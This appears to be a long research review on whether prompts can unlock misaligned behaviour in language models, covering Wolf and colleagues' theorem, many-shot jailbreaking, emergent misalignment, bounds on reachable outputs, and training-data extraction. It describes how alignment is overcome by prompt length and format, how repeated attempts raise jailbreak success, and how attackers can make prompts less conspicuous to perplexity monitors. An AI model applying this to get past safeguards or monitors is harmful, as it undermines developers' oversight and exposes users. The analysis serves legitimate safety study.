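Nobody knows how to extract P₋ from a real model. Wolf and colleagues therefore made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 13B chat on statements that show the bad side of a behaviour. They compared the stand-in with the ordinary chat model on text from the stand-in, and got a β of about 20 for agreeableness and about half that for hostility to immigration.

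They then fed the chat model prompts from a stand-in model, one sentence at a time. After each sentence they generated 32 replies and classified each by hand as good or bad from its first sentence alone. After one sentence, all the replies were still good. The chat model lost its alignment within a few sentences, close to their estimate of three, which they based on how quickly its probabilities approached the stand-in's.

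However, the β of 20 and the loss of alignment come from different prompt formats. To measure β, Wolf and colleagues separated the stand-in's sentences with line breaks, because the chat model stayed aligned despite bad text in that format and could serve as P₊. To break the alignment, they trained the stand-in with the markers that separate turns in a chat, and the chat model became misaligned. In the line-break format, the chat model stayed far from the stand-in even after many sentences of bad text. If that stand-in had been a true part of the chat model with a weight of one in a billion, the gap should have closed within a few sentences. They say that the stand-ins are only approximations, but the contrast suggests that a prompt's format can matter as much as its length.

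They also ran the second test on the pretrained version of Llama 2 13B, which had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on human ratings that turns a text predictor into a polite assistant. It produced bad replies after a single sentence. Its β was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value in that test. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would undo some of the benefit. For example, ignoring the small terms for ε, a behaviour with α = 2% and β = 1 takes about as long a prompt as one with α = 1 in 485 million and β = 5. The comparison between the two models is imperfect because they used line breaks for the pretrained model and chat markers for the chat model.

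### Newer models switch in a similar way

These results cover one family of models from 2023, and they concern attitudes rather than dangerous instructions. Later work supports the general pattern, mostly through many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of the unwanted behaviour.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a formula much like the one above to the behaviour of seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The formula has a starting weight for each behaviour and a term for how fast examples shift that weight. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The training lowered the starting weight of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the fitted weight still rose to its maximum in both versions. As Wolf and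 colleagues assume, the training changed α but left the behaviour in the model.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements typical of, for instance, a psychopath or a narcissist. Before each question they placed up to 128 examples of answers that fitted this character. The probability of an answer in character stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off, as in the table above. They also steered the model's internal states. Their formula for the log odds of the character is

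log odds = b + c Nᵏ + a m

where *N* is the number of examples, *m* is the strength of the steering, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the data. On data they had held back, the predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's own. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the character to become the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. Someone who knew these constants for a product could estimate in advance how long a prompt it would withstand.

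The exponent *k* is below 1, so each example counts for less than the one before. Theorem 1 assumes that every sentence adds at least β of evidence on average, which makes the prompt length proportional to log 1/α. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues let the contribution of the *n*-th sentence shrink like β/n^η, where 0 ≤ η < 1. The evidence then grows like n^(1−η), which is the form that Bigelow and colleagues found. A working prompt still exists, but rarity gives more protection because the required length grows faster than log 1/α. If *k* is one half, doubling log 1/α makes the prompt four times as long instead of twice.

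The theorem would fail if the contributions shrank faster than 1/n. An endless prompt would then provide only a finite amount of evidence, and a small enough α would be safe. Tests with at most 128 examples can't rule this out for much longer prompts, although the model in the tests by Bigelow and colleagues had switched well before then.

An attacker can also keep the prompt the same and ask many times. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) extends the theory to this case with a different statistical model. It finds that the share of harmful requests the model still refuses falls slowly with more attempts when there is little or no injected attack text, but can fall exponentially when the injection is long. An exponential fall can also come from the test set itself. Any finite set of requests contains a hardest one, and once there are enough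 attempts to break even that one fairly often, the share still refused falls exponentially whatever the general law. This begins at roughly 1 divided by the success rate of a single attempt on the hardest request, which *Escaping Alignment* (2026) defines as the test set's "resolution budget".

### Whether models really update like this

The good fit of a Bayesian formula does not prove that models use Bayesian reasoning. Arora and colleagues found that formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted real models about equally well, and they say they have not proved that models are Bayesian learners. Their Bayesian formula did better than the others at one task, predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, in tests on small models trained on artificial data.

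Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, go further and argue that experiments falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Suppose a model reads a series of coin tosses whose order carries no information and forecasts a later toss. If the model is a Bayesian learner, generating a few more tosses itself and adding them to the series should not change its forecast on average, because it has learned nothing new. This is called the martingale property. Falck and colleagues found violations of it in language models, and found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should.

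Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, offer a partial answer. They accept that models often change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order, which an exact Bayesian learner would not do with such data. But they treat this as a matter of degree and measure how much accuracy the models lose. A model can differ from a Bayesian learner for each order and still predict nearly as well.

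A model can fail the test of Falck and colleagues and still meet the conditions of Theorem 1 of Wolf and colleagues. Any program that gives probabilities to next tokens also defines a probability for every whole text. If those probabilities can be written as a weighted sum of two parts, the shift in weights follows from arithmetic, whatever happens inside the model. The parts may depend on the order of sentences in any way. Failing the test is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to estimate α and β from a few measurements and predict how long a prompt a given model will withstand, because such estimates require the parts to behave regularly.

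### Whether there is an ill-behaved part to bring out

The most important assumption is that a suitable P₋ exists. In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues state the result, within the limits of their framework, for "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model". Softmax gives every text a positive probability, so under plain sampling this description covers every behaviour, but Theorem 1 requires much more than a positive probability.

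A model could start one text in a billion with an insult and then always apologise and stay polite. The insult has a positive probability, and one could define P₋ as all the texts that start with it. But these texts are polite from the second sentence on, so P₋ doesn't meet the condition that its score is at most γ after every prompt. The theorem therefore does not apply, and the model might keep apologising however many insults the prompt contains.

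The theorem's conditions require that a fixed fraction α of the model's unprompted texts come from a part that keeps behaving badly however long the text gets. This already implies that there are texts after which the model stays bad. The theorem adds the rate, showing that a prompt of a few sentences can overcome odds of hundreds of millions to one.

Wolf and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that one can always divide a model by the sources of its training data. This is reasonable for a pretrained model, which imitates those sources, but less so after RLHF, which trains the model on rewards for its replies instead of on texts to imitate. They also show that LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters represent good and bad statements differently. For 100 behaviours, a simple classifier could tell the two apart from the models' internal vectors with an average accuracy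 of about 95%. But a model has to distinguish rude from polite sentences to understand them, so this is weak evidence that some part of it would go on being rude. Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how real models divide up to future work.

Some of that work now exists, and it supports their view. When researchers fine-tune a model on code with hidden security flaws, it often starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Marks and colleagues explain that training on such code makes the model more likely to take on a malicious character, which would also behave harmfully elsewhere. When the training requests openly ask for insecure code, writing it is no sign of malice, and the harmful answers on other subjects disappear.

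*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's internal vectors. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data share these directions, which are present before fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never had the bad training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. This is strong evidence that an aligned model can contain a coherent ill-behaved character, which can't be inferred just from softmax giving every token a nonzero probability. It is weaker evidence about prompts, because Mishra and colleagues proved that adding vectors almost surely puts a model into internal states that no text prompt can match exactly.

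*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) provides evidence from text alone. A model with an ordinary prompt at first assigns very low probability to text written in some other role. As it reads more of the text, the probabilities it assigns rise towards those of a model whose prompt describes the role. One would expect this if the weight were moving from the Assistant to the other character, though the paper calls the Bayesian reading speculative.

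### Limits on length and on finding the prompt

Theorem 1 guarantees a prompt for every α above zero, but real models accept only a limited amount of text. Wolf and colleagues note in a footnote that their definitions can be restricted to texts that fit, and suggest that a cap on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. The cap would have to be very tight. With β = 10 and a limit of 100 sentences, a developer would have to reduce α below about 10⁻⁴³⁰ before the theorem stopped guaranteeing a prompt. Even if the evidence grew only with the square root of the length, the figure would be around 10⁻⁴². Length limits therefore offer little protection where the other assumptions hold, and a product that reads long documents can't impose strict ones.

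The proof draws the prompt's sentences from P₋, which no attacker can access, so finding the prompt is a separate problem. Wolf and colleagues reply that their fine-tuned stand-in for P₋ worked well enough. They also prove that an attacker who could sample from the true P₋ would not need luck. Given their estimates for Llama 2, at least 90% of six-sentence prompts sampled this way would work.

But an attacker who can fine-tune a stand-in model doesn't need the prompt, so the result matters more for closed models, whose users can only send prompts. Attackers there have to write the bad text themselves or get it from another model. This can work, since ordinary examples in the prompt were enough to switch the models to bad behaviour in the many-shot experiments.

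The mechanism also helps defenders detect some attacks. *Blink of an eye* (2025) describes a jailbreak in nearly the same terms, as text to which the unaligned part of a model assigns a much higher probability than the aligned part does. It notes that this explains why monitors that flag improbable text catch some attacks. A prompt made of sentences that the aligned part would almost never produce tends to stand out. An attacker can choose less conspicuous sentences, but each shifts the odds less, so the prompt has to be longer.

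### The exception for behaviour that is gone

Wolf and colleagues claim only that training is unsafe if it "attenuates an undesired behavior but does not remove it altogether". If training removes the behaviour completely, α is zero and log 1/α is infinite, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any prompt will bring the behaviour out.

Removal in this sense has to mean that no part of the model would continue the behaviour once a prompt had started it. It can't require bad sentences to have zero probability, because softmax rules that out. The imaginary model that insults someone once in a billion texts and then apologises would pass this test, but a model that almost never insults anyone and would keep going once started would fail. The two could look identical to a tester who only counts insults in normal use. The tester would have to start each model off with several sentences of abuse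 and see whether it continues.

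## The view that most outputs cannot be reached by any prompt

Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one output, so a model can't produce more distinct outputs than there are prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000¹⁰ prompts of up to 10 tokens and 50,000¹² texts of 12 tokens. These prompts can therefore produce at most about one in 2.5 billion of the 12-token texts, whatever the model's weights. No compression program can shrink every file for the same reason, since there are fewer short files than long ones.

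The counting argument applies only if the prompt is shorter than the output. There are far more 20-token prompts than 12-token texts, so counting can't settle whether 20-token prompts can produce every 12-token text. A user can put a text into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. If a model could copy every text perfectly, a prompt slightly longer than the text could always produce it.

Even a model that copies perfectly can't produce every output if the prompt and output must both fit into its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. An output that takes up more than half the window leaves room only for a shorter prompt, so most texts of that length are unreachable.

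### The limit for soft prompts

Soft prompts need a different count, because there are infinitely many vectors if their entries can be any real numbers. Meyer and colleagues get a finite number from the rounding in real computers. They assume that every entry of a vector lies between −r and r, and that the model can't distinguish values within the same interval of width ε. The bound then takes four steps:

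1. One entry has at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values.
2. A vector with *d* entries has at most (1 + 2r/ε)ᵈ distinguishable versions.
3. A soft prompt of *m* vectors has at most (1 + 2r/ε)ᵈᵐ distinguishable versions.
4. Each version has one greedy output, so there are at most (1 + 2r/ε)ᵈᵐ outputs.

If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are Vⁿ texts of *n* tokens. Some of these texts must be unreachable once Vⁿ exceeds the number of outputs, which happens when

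n > m × d ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

Everything after *m* is fixed for a given model, so the limit on length is proportional to the number of vectors. Beyond that limit, each extra token multiplies the number of possible texts by V but leaves the maximum number that can be reached unchanged, so the maximum share that can be reached falls by a factor of V per token.

For Pythia-160M, a small open model with d = 768 and V = 50,304, Meyer and colleagues estimate *r* at 63.6. They set ε to 1/1024, the gap between 1 and the next larger number in a common 16-bit format. Each entry then has about 130,000 distinguishable values, which gives a limit of 835 tokens per vector.

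| Length of text | Largest share of texts that one vector could reach |
|---|---|
| 835 tokens | 100% |
| 836 tokens | 1 in 190 |
| 837 tokens | 1 in 10 million |
| 840 tokens | 1 in 10²¹ |

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler count. A vector of *d* 16-bit numbers holds 16d bits, and choosing one token from the vocabulary takes log₂ V bits, so the vector can specify at most 16d / log₂ V tokens. For Pythia-160M this gives 787 tokens, slightly fewer than 835, because 16-bit numbers are spaced more widely the further they are from zero, while the first count uses the same small ε everywhere. The simpler count gives the lower limit for six of the seven models whose constants Meyer and colleagues list, and it doesn't require an estimate of *r*.

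In principle, one vector could replace several hundred text tokens. Text prompts are much more limited and can determine at most about one output token per prompt token.

### How much text fits into one vector

These limits are upper bounds. To measure how much a soft prompt can produce in practice, Kuratov and colleagues developed a method called cramming. They freeze the model's weights and put one or more adjustable vectors in front of a text. They then use gradient descent to tune the vectors, separately for each text, so that each token of the text becomes as likely as possible.

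Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of random words, from a single vector. The test was fairly lenient because it required only 99% of the tokens to be right, and the model was always given the correct text up to the token it had to predict. In normal generation, one wrong token can make everything after it wrong.

Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit depends on how surprising the text is to the model, not on its length. One vector reduced the total surprise (cross-entropy) by an average of 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction published after the model's release, and 4,541 for random words. If a text contained less surprise than the vector could remove, the model reproduced it. The model can reproduce longer passages of natural text than of random words because it predicts much of natural text unaided. Having seen the books in training seems to have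 made little difference, since the reduction was similar for the new fan fiction.

The quality of the model matters too. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector, while the older Pythia-1.4B reproduced only 160 from a vector of the same size. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce all of *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, from 128 vectors.

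Meyer and colleagues used the same method with a stricter test, requiring the model to generate the whole text exactly under greedy decoding. They tested 11 models with up to about 3 billion parameters on book passages and strings of random tokens, using 20 targets for each combination of text length and number of vectors. The models reproduced nearly all short targets, but the success rate dropped sharply past a certain length.

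For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the length at which half the targets failed grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, from one to five, for both book passages and random strings. The drop was less regular in the Gemma and Llama models, but the growth was still roughly linear. The count predicts both the sharp drop and the linear growth.

However, the drop came much earlier than the count requires. For book passages, the predicted limit was 7.8 to 20.4 times the observed one across seven models. Meyer and colleagues reduced this to between 4.6 and 10.8 times by replacing the ball of radius *r* with a smaller shape that fits the model's internal vectors more closely, and by no longer assuming that every token ranks first in an equally large region of that space. When they sampled 50 million points for each model, one token ranked first at 81% of the points in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, while most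 tokens had tiny regions, which makes texts made of those tokens harder to reach.

The refined figures are estimates rather than strict bounds because they assume that the sizes of the regions at successive steps are independent. Meyer and colleagues expect this assumption to make the limit too generous, if anything, but they have not proved it.

The count probably does not cause the sharp drop. For Pythia-160M, the observed limit is about 90 tokens per vector, based on a ratio of 9.2. The count would allow a single vector to reach every text of 200 tokens, but the search mostly fails at that length. Either something other than the number of distinguishable inputs limits the model, or gradient descent fails to find prompts that exist.

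The observed limit also depends on the test. The figures for Llama-3.2-1B in Meyer and colleagues imply about 140 tokens per vector, while the earlier experiments got 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector. Part of this gap is probably due to the more lenient test in the earlier experiments.

Book passages are also not a strict test of the bound, because they make up a minute fraction of all token sequences. A model could reach every book passage of a certain length and still miss almost every sequence of that length. Random strings are a fairer test, and for Qwen-2.5-1.5B the observed limit was lower on them than on book passages, so the gap to the bound was wider.

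### Prompts of any length

A limit that grows with the length of the prompt is little help to a defender if an attacker can use a very long prompt. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, had already argued that a model can memorise only a limited amount from a prompt, however long the prompt is. The 2026 paper applies the same idea to outputs and concludes that, beyond some length, almost all texts are unreachable by prompts of any length. This conclusion needs a much stronger assumption than ordinary rounding.

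Attention computes weighted averages, so if we ignore the order of the tokens, only the proportions of the different vectors matter, and writing the whole prompt twice changes nothing. We can therefore treat a long prompt as a mixture of vectors. The Wasserstein distance between two mixtures is how far, on average, the vectors of one have to move to turn it into the other. The assumption is that a model can't distinguish mixtures closer than some fixed distance. In a prompt of a million vectors, replacing one vector moves the mixture by only a millionth of the distance between the old vector and the new one. If the assumption holds, no single replacement makes any difference in a long enough prompt.

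Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that this does not follow from rounding alone. They offer a weaker alternative: deleting or duplicating a small enough fraction of the tokens does not change the model's output. They consider this trivially true for a fraction of 0.001%. But in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, 0.001% is one token, and deleting the word "not" from a question at the end could easily change the answer. Attention can give any one token only so much more weight than another, so as the prompt grows, each token's share of the average must eventually become too small to survive rounding. That might happen only in prompts far longer than any real model accepts.

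If its assumption holds, the theorem proves that a limit exists, but the limit is too high to have any practical effect. With the constants for Pythia-160M, the theorem rules out most texts only beyond a length that takes about 4,000 digits to write, whereas the model's context window is 2,048 tokens.

Meyer and colleagues also present a copying test as an illustration of this ceiling. They trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, stopping when the copies were perfect or after 10,000 training steps, then tested them on longer strings. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and fell abruptly beyond a length that differed between models.

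The ceiling in the theorem is too far away to explain this. A simpler explanation is that the models learned a way of copying that does not extend much beyond the lengths in their training data. A string that a model fails to copy from one prompt may still be reachable from another. But the test does show that asking a model to repeat a text, the easy way to reach any output, is unreliable for long random strings.

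### When attention cannot be steered

Counting does not show which outputs are out of reach. In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues took a step toward identifying them by examining how a single attention layer behaves when an attacker controls only some of its input text and the rest, such as a company's system prompt, is fixed.

Consider one position in the fixed text, and let *a* be the layer's output there before the attacker adds anything. The attacker's *k* tokens draw a share *s* of the attention, so the new output is

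(1 − s) a + s u

where *u* is the weighted average of what the attacker's tokens contribute. Suppose the attacker wants the output to be some vector *y*. The part of *a* at right angles to *y* is in the way, and *u* has to cancel it. Call the length of that part *p*, and let *L* be the greatest length *u* can have. Cancelling is possible only if (1 − s)p ≤ sL, which means

p ≤ L × s/(1 − s)

The ratio s/(1 − s) compares the attention on the attacker's tokens with the attention on the fixed text. If *w* is the most attention a single added token can attract and *g* is the total for the fixed text, both before the layer scales them to add up to one, the ratio is at most kw/g. The target is therefore unreachable whenever

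p > k × Lw/g

For example, with L = 2, w = 5, g = 50 and p = 1, the right-hand side is 0.2k, so no prompt of four tokens or fewer can produce the target. The condition gets harder to meet as *k* grows, and longer prompts leave fewer targets unreachable.

The theorem covers only a single attention layer. In a real model, later steps could remove the obstacle it describes. Greedy decoding also requires only that the right token rank first, not that the layer produce an exact vector. The theorem therefore explains how fixed text can limit the effect of a short prompt, but it doesn't identify any text that a whole model can't produce.

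Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to 10 tokens that would make whole models produce a chosen token after a Wikipedia snippet. They succeeded for 97% of the tokens that actually came next in the text. With Falcon-7b, they succeeded for 89% of the model's 75 most likely next tokens, but only 46% of tokens drawn uniformly at random. Among the randomly drawn tokens they reached, unlikely ones did not need longer prompts than likely ones, so a token's original probability is a poor guide to how long a prompt it needs.

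The number of prompts can't explain the failures, because Falcon-7b has about 10⁴⁸ possible prompts of 10 tokens and only 65,536 tokens to reach. The fixed snippet may have prevented the model from producing some tokens, as the theorem suggests can happen, or the search may have been too weak. Bhargava and colleagues used one method for prompts of up to three tokens and another for four to ten, and neither tries more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. They therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what is reachable, since an output may be reachable even if the search finds no prompt for it.

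The targets were also single tokens, and Bhargava and colleagues left longer texts to later work.

### Tokens that can never rank first

Researchers can prove, without searching through prompts, that one kind of output is unreachable. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) showed that the position of a token's embedding among the others can prevent the token from ever getting a high probability.

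Suppose that the model's final vector has two entries, *x* and *y*, and that four tokens have these rows in the output matrix:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (0, 1)
- C: (−1, −1)
- D: (0, 0)

The scores are *x* for A, *y* for B, −*x* − *y* for C and 0 for D. The scores of A, B and C add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or more, and D can never score higher than all three. D lies inside the triangle formed by the other tokens. Any token inside the convex hull of the others has the same limit, because its score is a weighted average of theirs and can't exceed the highest.

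With more dimensions, a token is much less likely to be unable to rank first. If the vectors had only one entry, only the two tokens at the ends of the line could rank first. In two dimensions, only tokens at the corners of a polygon can, but with hundreds of dimensions almost every token is at a corner. Grivas and colleagues found that with 10,000 randomly placed tokens and more than about 30 dimensions, one would expect every token to be able to rank first. Real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports a check of two more language models, which also found no token that was unable to rank first.

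Grivas and colleagues did find such tokens in 13 translation models, all from one collection of 32. Only two of the tokens were recognisable pieces of words. One was "erecti", which occurs in misspellings and rare medical terms. Even then, the text may still be reachable, since a model can usually spell the same letters with other tokens. A proof that a string of letters is unreachable would have to rule out every way of dividing it into tokens.

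Other tokens can rank first in theory but hardly ever do, because they are so rare in the training data that the model has learned little about them. Grivas and colleagues found that rare tokens were generally the hardest to show capable of ranking first, and they note that earlier layers might struggle to produce the final vectors such a token needs. In most of the models that Meyer and colleagues sampled, the typical token ranked first in between a millionth and a hundred-millionth of the space of final vectors. The regions where each token ranks first were closer in size in Gemma-3-270M, a small model with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. Meyer and colleagues suggest that many of its tokens have had so little training that their rows in the output matrix are still close to random.

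Someone who can choose the final vector can pick one inside the region, however small it is. A small region may be harder to reach by typing text, which could be one reason why prompts so often failed to produce the unlikely tokens in the Falcon-7b experiment.

### Why this does not contradict surjectivity

Jiang and Haghtalab proved that for GPT-style layers every output has an input that produces it, while Meyer and colleagues proved that most long outputs have no such input. Both results can be true because they use different definitions of inputs and outputs.

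The surjectivity proof uses exact real numbers as inputs. A single real number has infinitely many digits and could encode any amount of text, so a counting argument cannot limit the outputs that exact inputs produce. The proof also allows inputs of any size, and it needs large ones to reach distant targets. Rounding the inputs and limiting their size leaves only finitely many of them.

But the most important difference is how many inputs the attacker chooses. The GPT-2 demonstration had one input vector for each of its 45 tokens. By the count for Pythia-160M, 45 vectors of that size would not make any text necessarily unreachable until the texts were more than 37,000 tokens long, so one token per vector is far below the limit. In ordinary generation the attacker chooses only the prompt, and by Theorem B.3 surjectivity onto vectors then fails after two steps.

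Earlier theorists had also proved that the right soft prompt can make a transformer designed for the purpose approximate any function from a broad class, but the prompt can be extremely long. Meyer and colleagues calculated in 2025 that one of these designs needs a prompt with more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ numbers to memorise two short input-output pairs.

### Which texts the count rules out

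The main objection to treating these results as reassuring for security is that most of the unreachable texts are gibberish that no attacker wants. Almost every sequence of 100 random tokens is meaningless.

Counting prompts rules out little sensible text, as a rough calculation shows. If a model gives each token of a sensible 100-token text a probability of 30%, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻⁵². The probabilities of all texts add up to one, so there are at most about 10⁵² such texts, out of 10⁴⁷⁰ in total. There are about 10⁵⁶ 12-token prompts, enough for each sensible text to have its own, even though these prompts reach at most one in 10⁴¹³ of all 100-token texts.

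(Whether those prompts exist is a separate matter. Many prompts lead to the same output, and nothing guarantees that the model uses its prompts so economically.)

The cramming experiments support the objection. In Llama-3.1-8B, soft prompts produced passages of natural text about twice as long as sequences of random words. The fan fiction results show that a text does not have to be in the training data to be produced this way. Harmful instructions are usually ordinary prose or code, so they are probably among the easier outputs to produce.

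The counting argument also can't show that any particular text is unreachable, because it proves that such texts exist without identifying them. Nor can a text's length show this. Meyer and colleagues note that almost all texts beyond a certain length are unreachable, but there is no length beyond which all of them are. For example, a model that gets stuck repeating a word can produce an endless text from a short prompt. To show that a particular set of instructions is unreachable, a developer would need to use some property of the model to prove that no prompt produces it. So far, such proofs exist only for single tokens.

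An attacker rarely needs one exact text. The same instructions can be worded in a vast number of ways, and the attacker needs only one of them to be reachable. The count is therefore compatible with the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, which guarantees a prompt for a kind of behaviour but not for a particular text. An attacker can also get around a limit on the length of a single output by asking for a long text in pieces, with a new prompt for each piece, and joining them.

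The count does refute the claim that a short prompt can make a model produce any text at all. It is also useful in arguments about what a model has memorised. If a 10-token prompt makes a model reproduce a page of a novel word for word, the prompt is far too short to have specified the page, so most of the information must have come from the weights.

### Unreachable texts under sampling

In their introduction, Meyer and colleagues write that no "inference strategy" can make a model generate an unreachable text. This is too strong, because plain sampling gives every text a positive probability. They later write, more carefully, that an unreachable text has a probability of at most 50%.

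A limit of 50% gives little protection. A text might have one token with a probability of 49%, against 51% for a rival, while every other token is almost certain. Greedy decoding always picks the rival, so if no other prompt does better, the text is unreachable by that method. With sampling, however, the text appears in nearly half of all attempts, and someone who tries seven times has a 99% chance of getting it.

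The remark also includes beam search as an example, but the 50% limit does not apply to it. Beam search keeps several partial texts and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Suppose token A has a 60% probability and two equally likely continuations, while token B has a 40% probability and one certain continuation. Greedy decoding starts with A. Beam search compares the whole texts, which have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, and always returns the one that starts with B. Beam search could therefore consistently return a text that greedy decoding can't produce from any prompt. The original count still applies, because beam search also gives one output per prompt.

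A similar count works for sampling. The probabilities of a prompt's outputs add up to one, so each prompt can give a probability of one in a million or more to at most a million texts. Prompts of up to 10 tokens can therefore give that much probability to at most one in 2,500 of the 12-token texts, compared with one in 2.5 billion under greedy decoding. For 13-token texts, the limit is one in 125 million. If an attacker makes 50,000 times as many attempts for each text, the one in 2,500 limit applies to texts only one token longer.

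## The view that a reachable output need not be stored in the model

If someone types the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and tells a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot returns it word for word. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives this as the simplest example of an output that is not evidence of memorisation. The line came from the prompt, so a model that had never seen the book could also have repeated it.

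People who take this view can accept that the right prompt can make a model produce almost any text, but not that the text must therefore have been in the model. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that an output need not be a sign of memorisation, because users can coerce models into producing almost any string. The GPT-2 demonstration is an extreme case, because the researchers had tuned the input vectors using the same sentence that the model then produced.

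### Where the information in an output comes from

Any information in an output that is not in the prompt must come from the weights or from chance. The part that comes from chance can be measured in bits. A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin, and an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/p) bits. If a model assigns a passage probability *p* after some prompt, the prompt and the weights together determine all but log₂(1/p) bits of the passage, and those remaining bits must come out right by chance during sampling.

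For a passage of 100 tokens, the amount left to luck depends heavily on how well the model predicts each token:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the passage | Bits left to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1 in 38,000 | 15 |
| 50% | 1 in 10³⁰ | 100 |
| 20% | 1 in 10⁷⁰ | 232 |

Repeated sampling can supply the 15 bits in the second row, but not the 232 bits in the last.

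Suppose a model that never saw a 100-token passage gives each correct token a probability of 20%, while a model trained on the passage gives each one 90% after the same prompt. Encoding the passage takes about 232 bits with the first model and 15 with the second. Because the prompt is the same, the 217-bit difference must come from the second model's weights. Morris and colleagues define memorisation in much this way, as the number of bits a model saves in encoding a text compared with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language.

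The reference model's share is subtracted because weights supply skills as well as stored text. A model that can multiply may give all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ without ever having seen them. The digits are not in the prompt, so they come from the weights, which hold a method for computing them rather than a stored copy. Likewise, a model can write "cat" a thousand times on request without having memorised that text.

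Getting a correct copy by chance is also less useful to an attacker than the table suggests. Someone who draws 38,000 samples and gets one correct copy still has to pick it out, which takes about 15 bits of information, the same amount the model didn't supply. A thief can pick out correct phone or credit card numbers by testing them elsewhere, but someone looking for an unknown passage of prose usually can't tell which sample is correct.

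### Comparing the output with the shortest prompt

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) defines a text's adversarial compression ratio as the number of tokens in the text divided by the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it under greedy decoding. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text from the training data as memorised if its ratio is above 1. A prompt that quotes a text and asks the model to repeat it is longer than the text, so it can't raise the ratio above 1.

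Nobody can try every prompt, so the method searches for one that works. It starts with five random tokens and uses gradients to choose which to swap. If it finds a prompt that works, it repeats the search with one fewer token, and if it fails after a set number of steps, it repeats the search with five more.

The search used the Pythia models, whose training data is public. It never found a prompt shorter than the target for strings of random tokens, or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained. By this test, Pythia-1.4B had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations and some Wikipedia sentences, mainly ones that appear in many places online.

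The threshold of 1 is a convention. A freely chosen token from Pythia's vocabulary can carry almost 16 bits, while a token of ordinary prose may carry two or three, so four prompt tokens could in principle be enough to single out a 20-token sentence that the model has never seen. The news articles show that the search does not find such prompts in practice, so the evidence for memorisation depends on this control as much as on the ratio. A low ratio is weak evidence that a text was not memorised, because the search may have missed a shorter prompt.

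### The chance of extraction over many attempts

The more common test requires no search. Researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50. If it does, they have extracted the passage. Companies that report such tests usually use greedy decoding. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can mislead. In one example, the greedy output of Pythia-12B matched the original for 36 tokens and then diverged because the correct next token ranked second. With top-k sampling, the correct continuation appeared in 16.2% of attempts.

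Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts it takes. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To get the text at least once with probability *p*, someone needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If each attempt has a probability *q* = 16.2% of producing the text, 14 attempts give a 90% chance of producing it at least once. Researchers can calculate *q* without drawing samples by running the model once over the text and multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens.

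They tested 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and repeated sampling extracted up to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. But a greedy test can also exaggerate the risk from users who have few attempts. When an email counted as extracted only if it had a 99.9% chance of appearing at least once, sampling from the smaller model took about 169 attempts per email to extract as many emails as greedy decoding.

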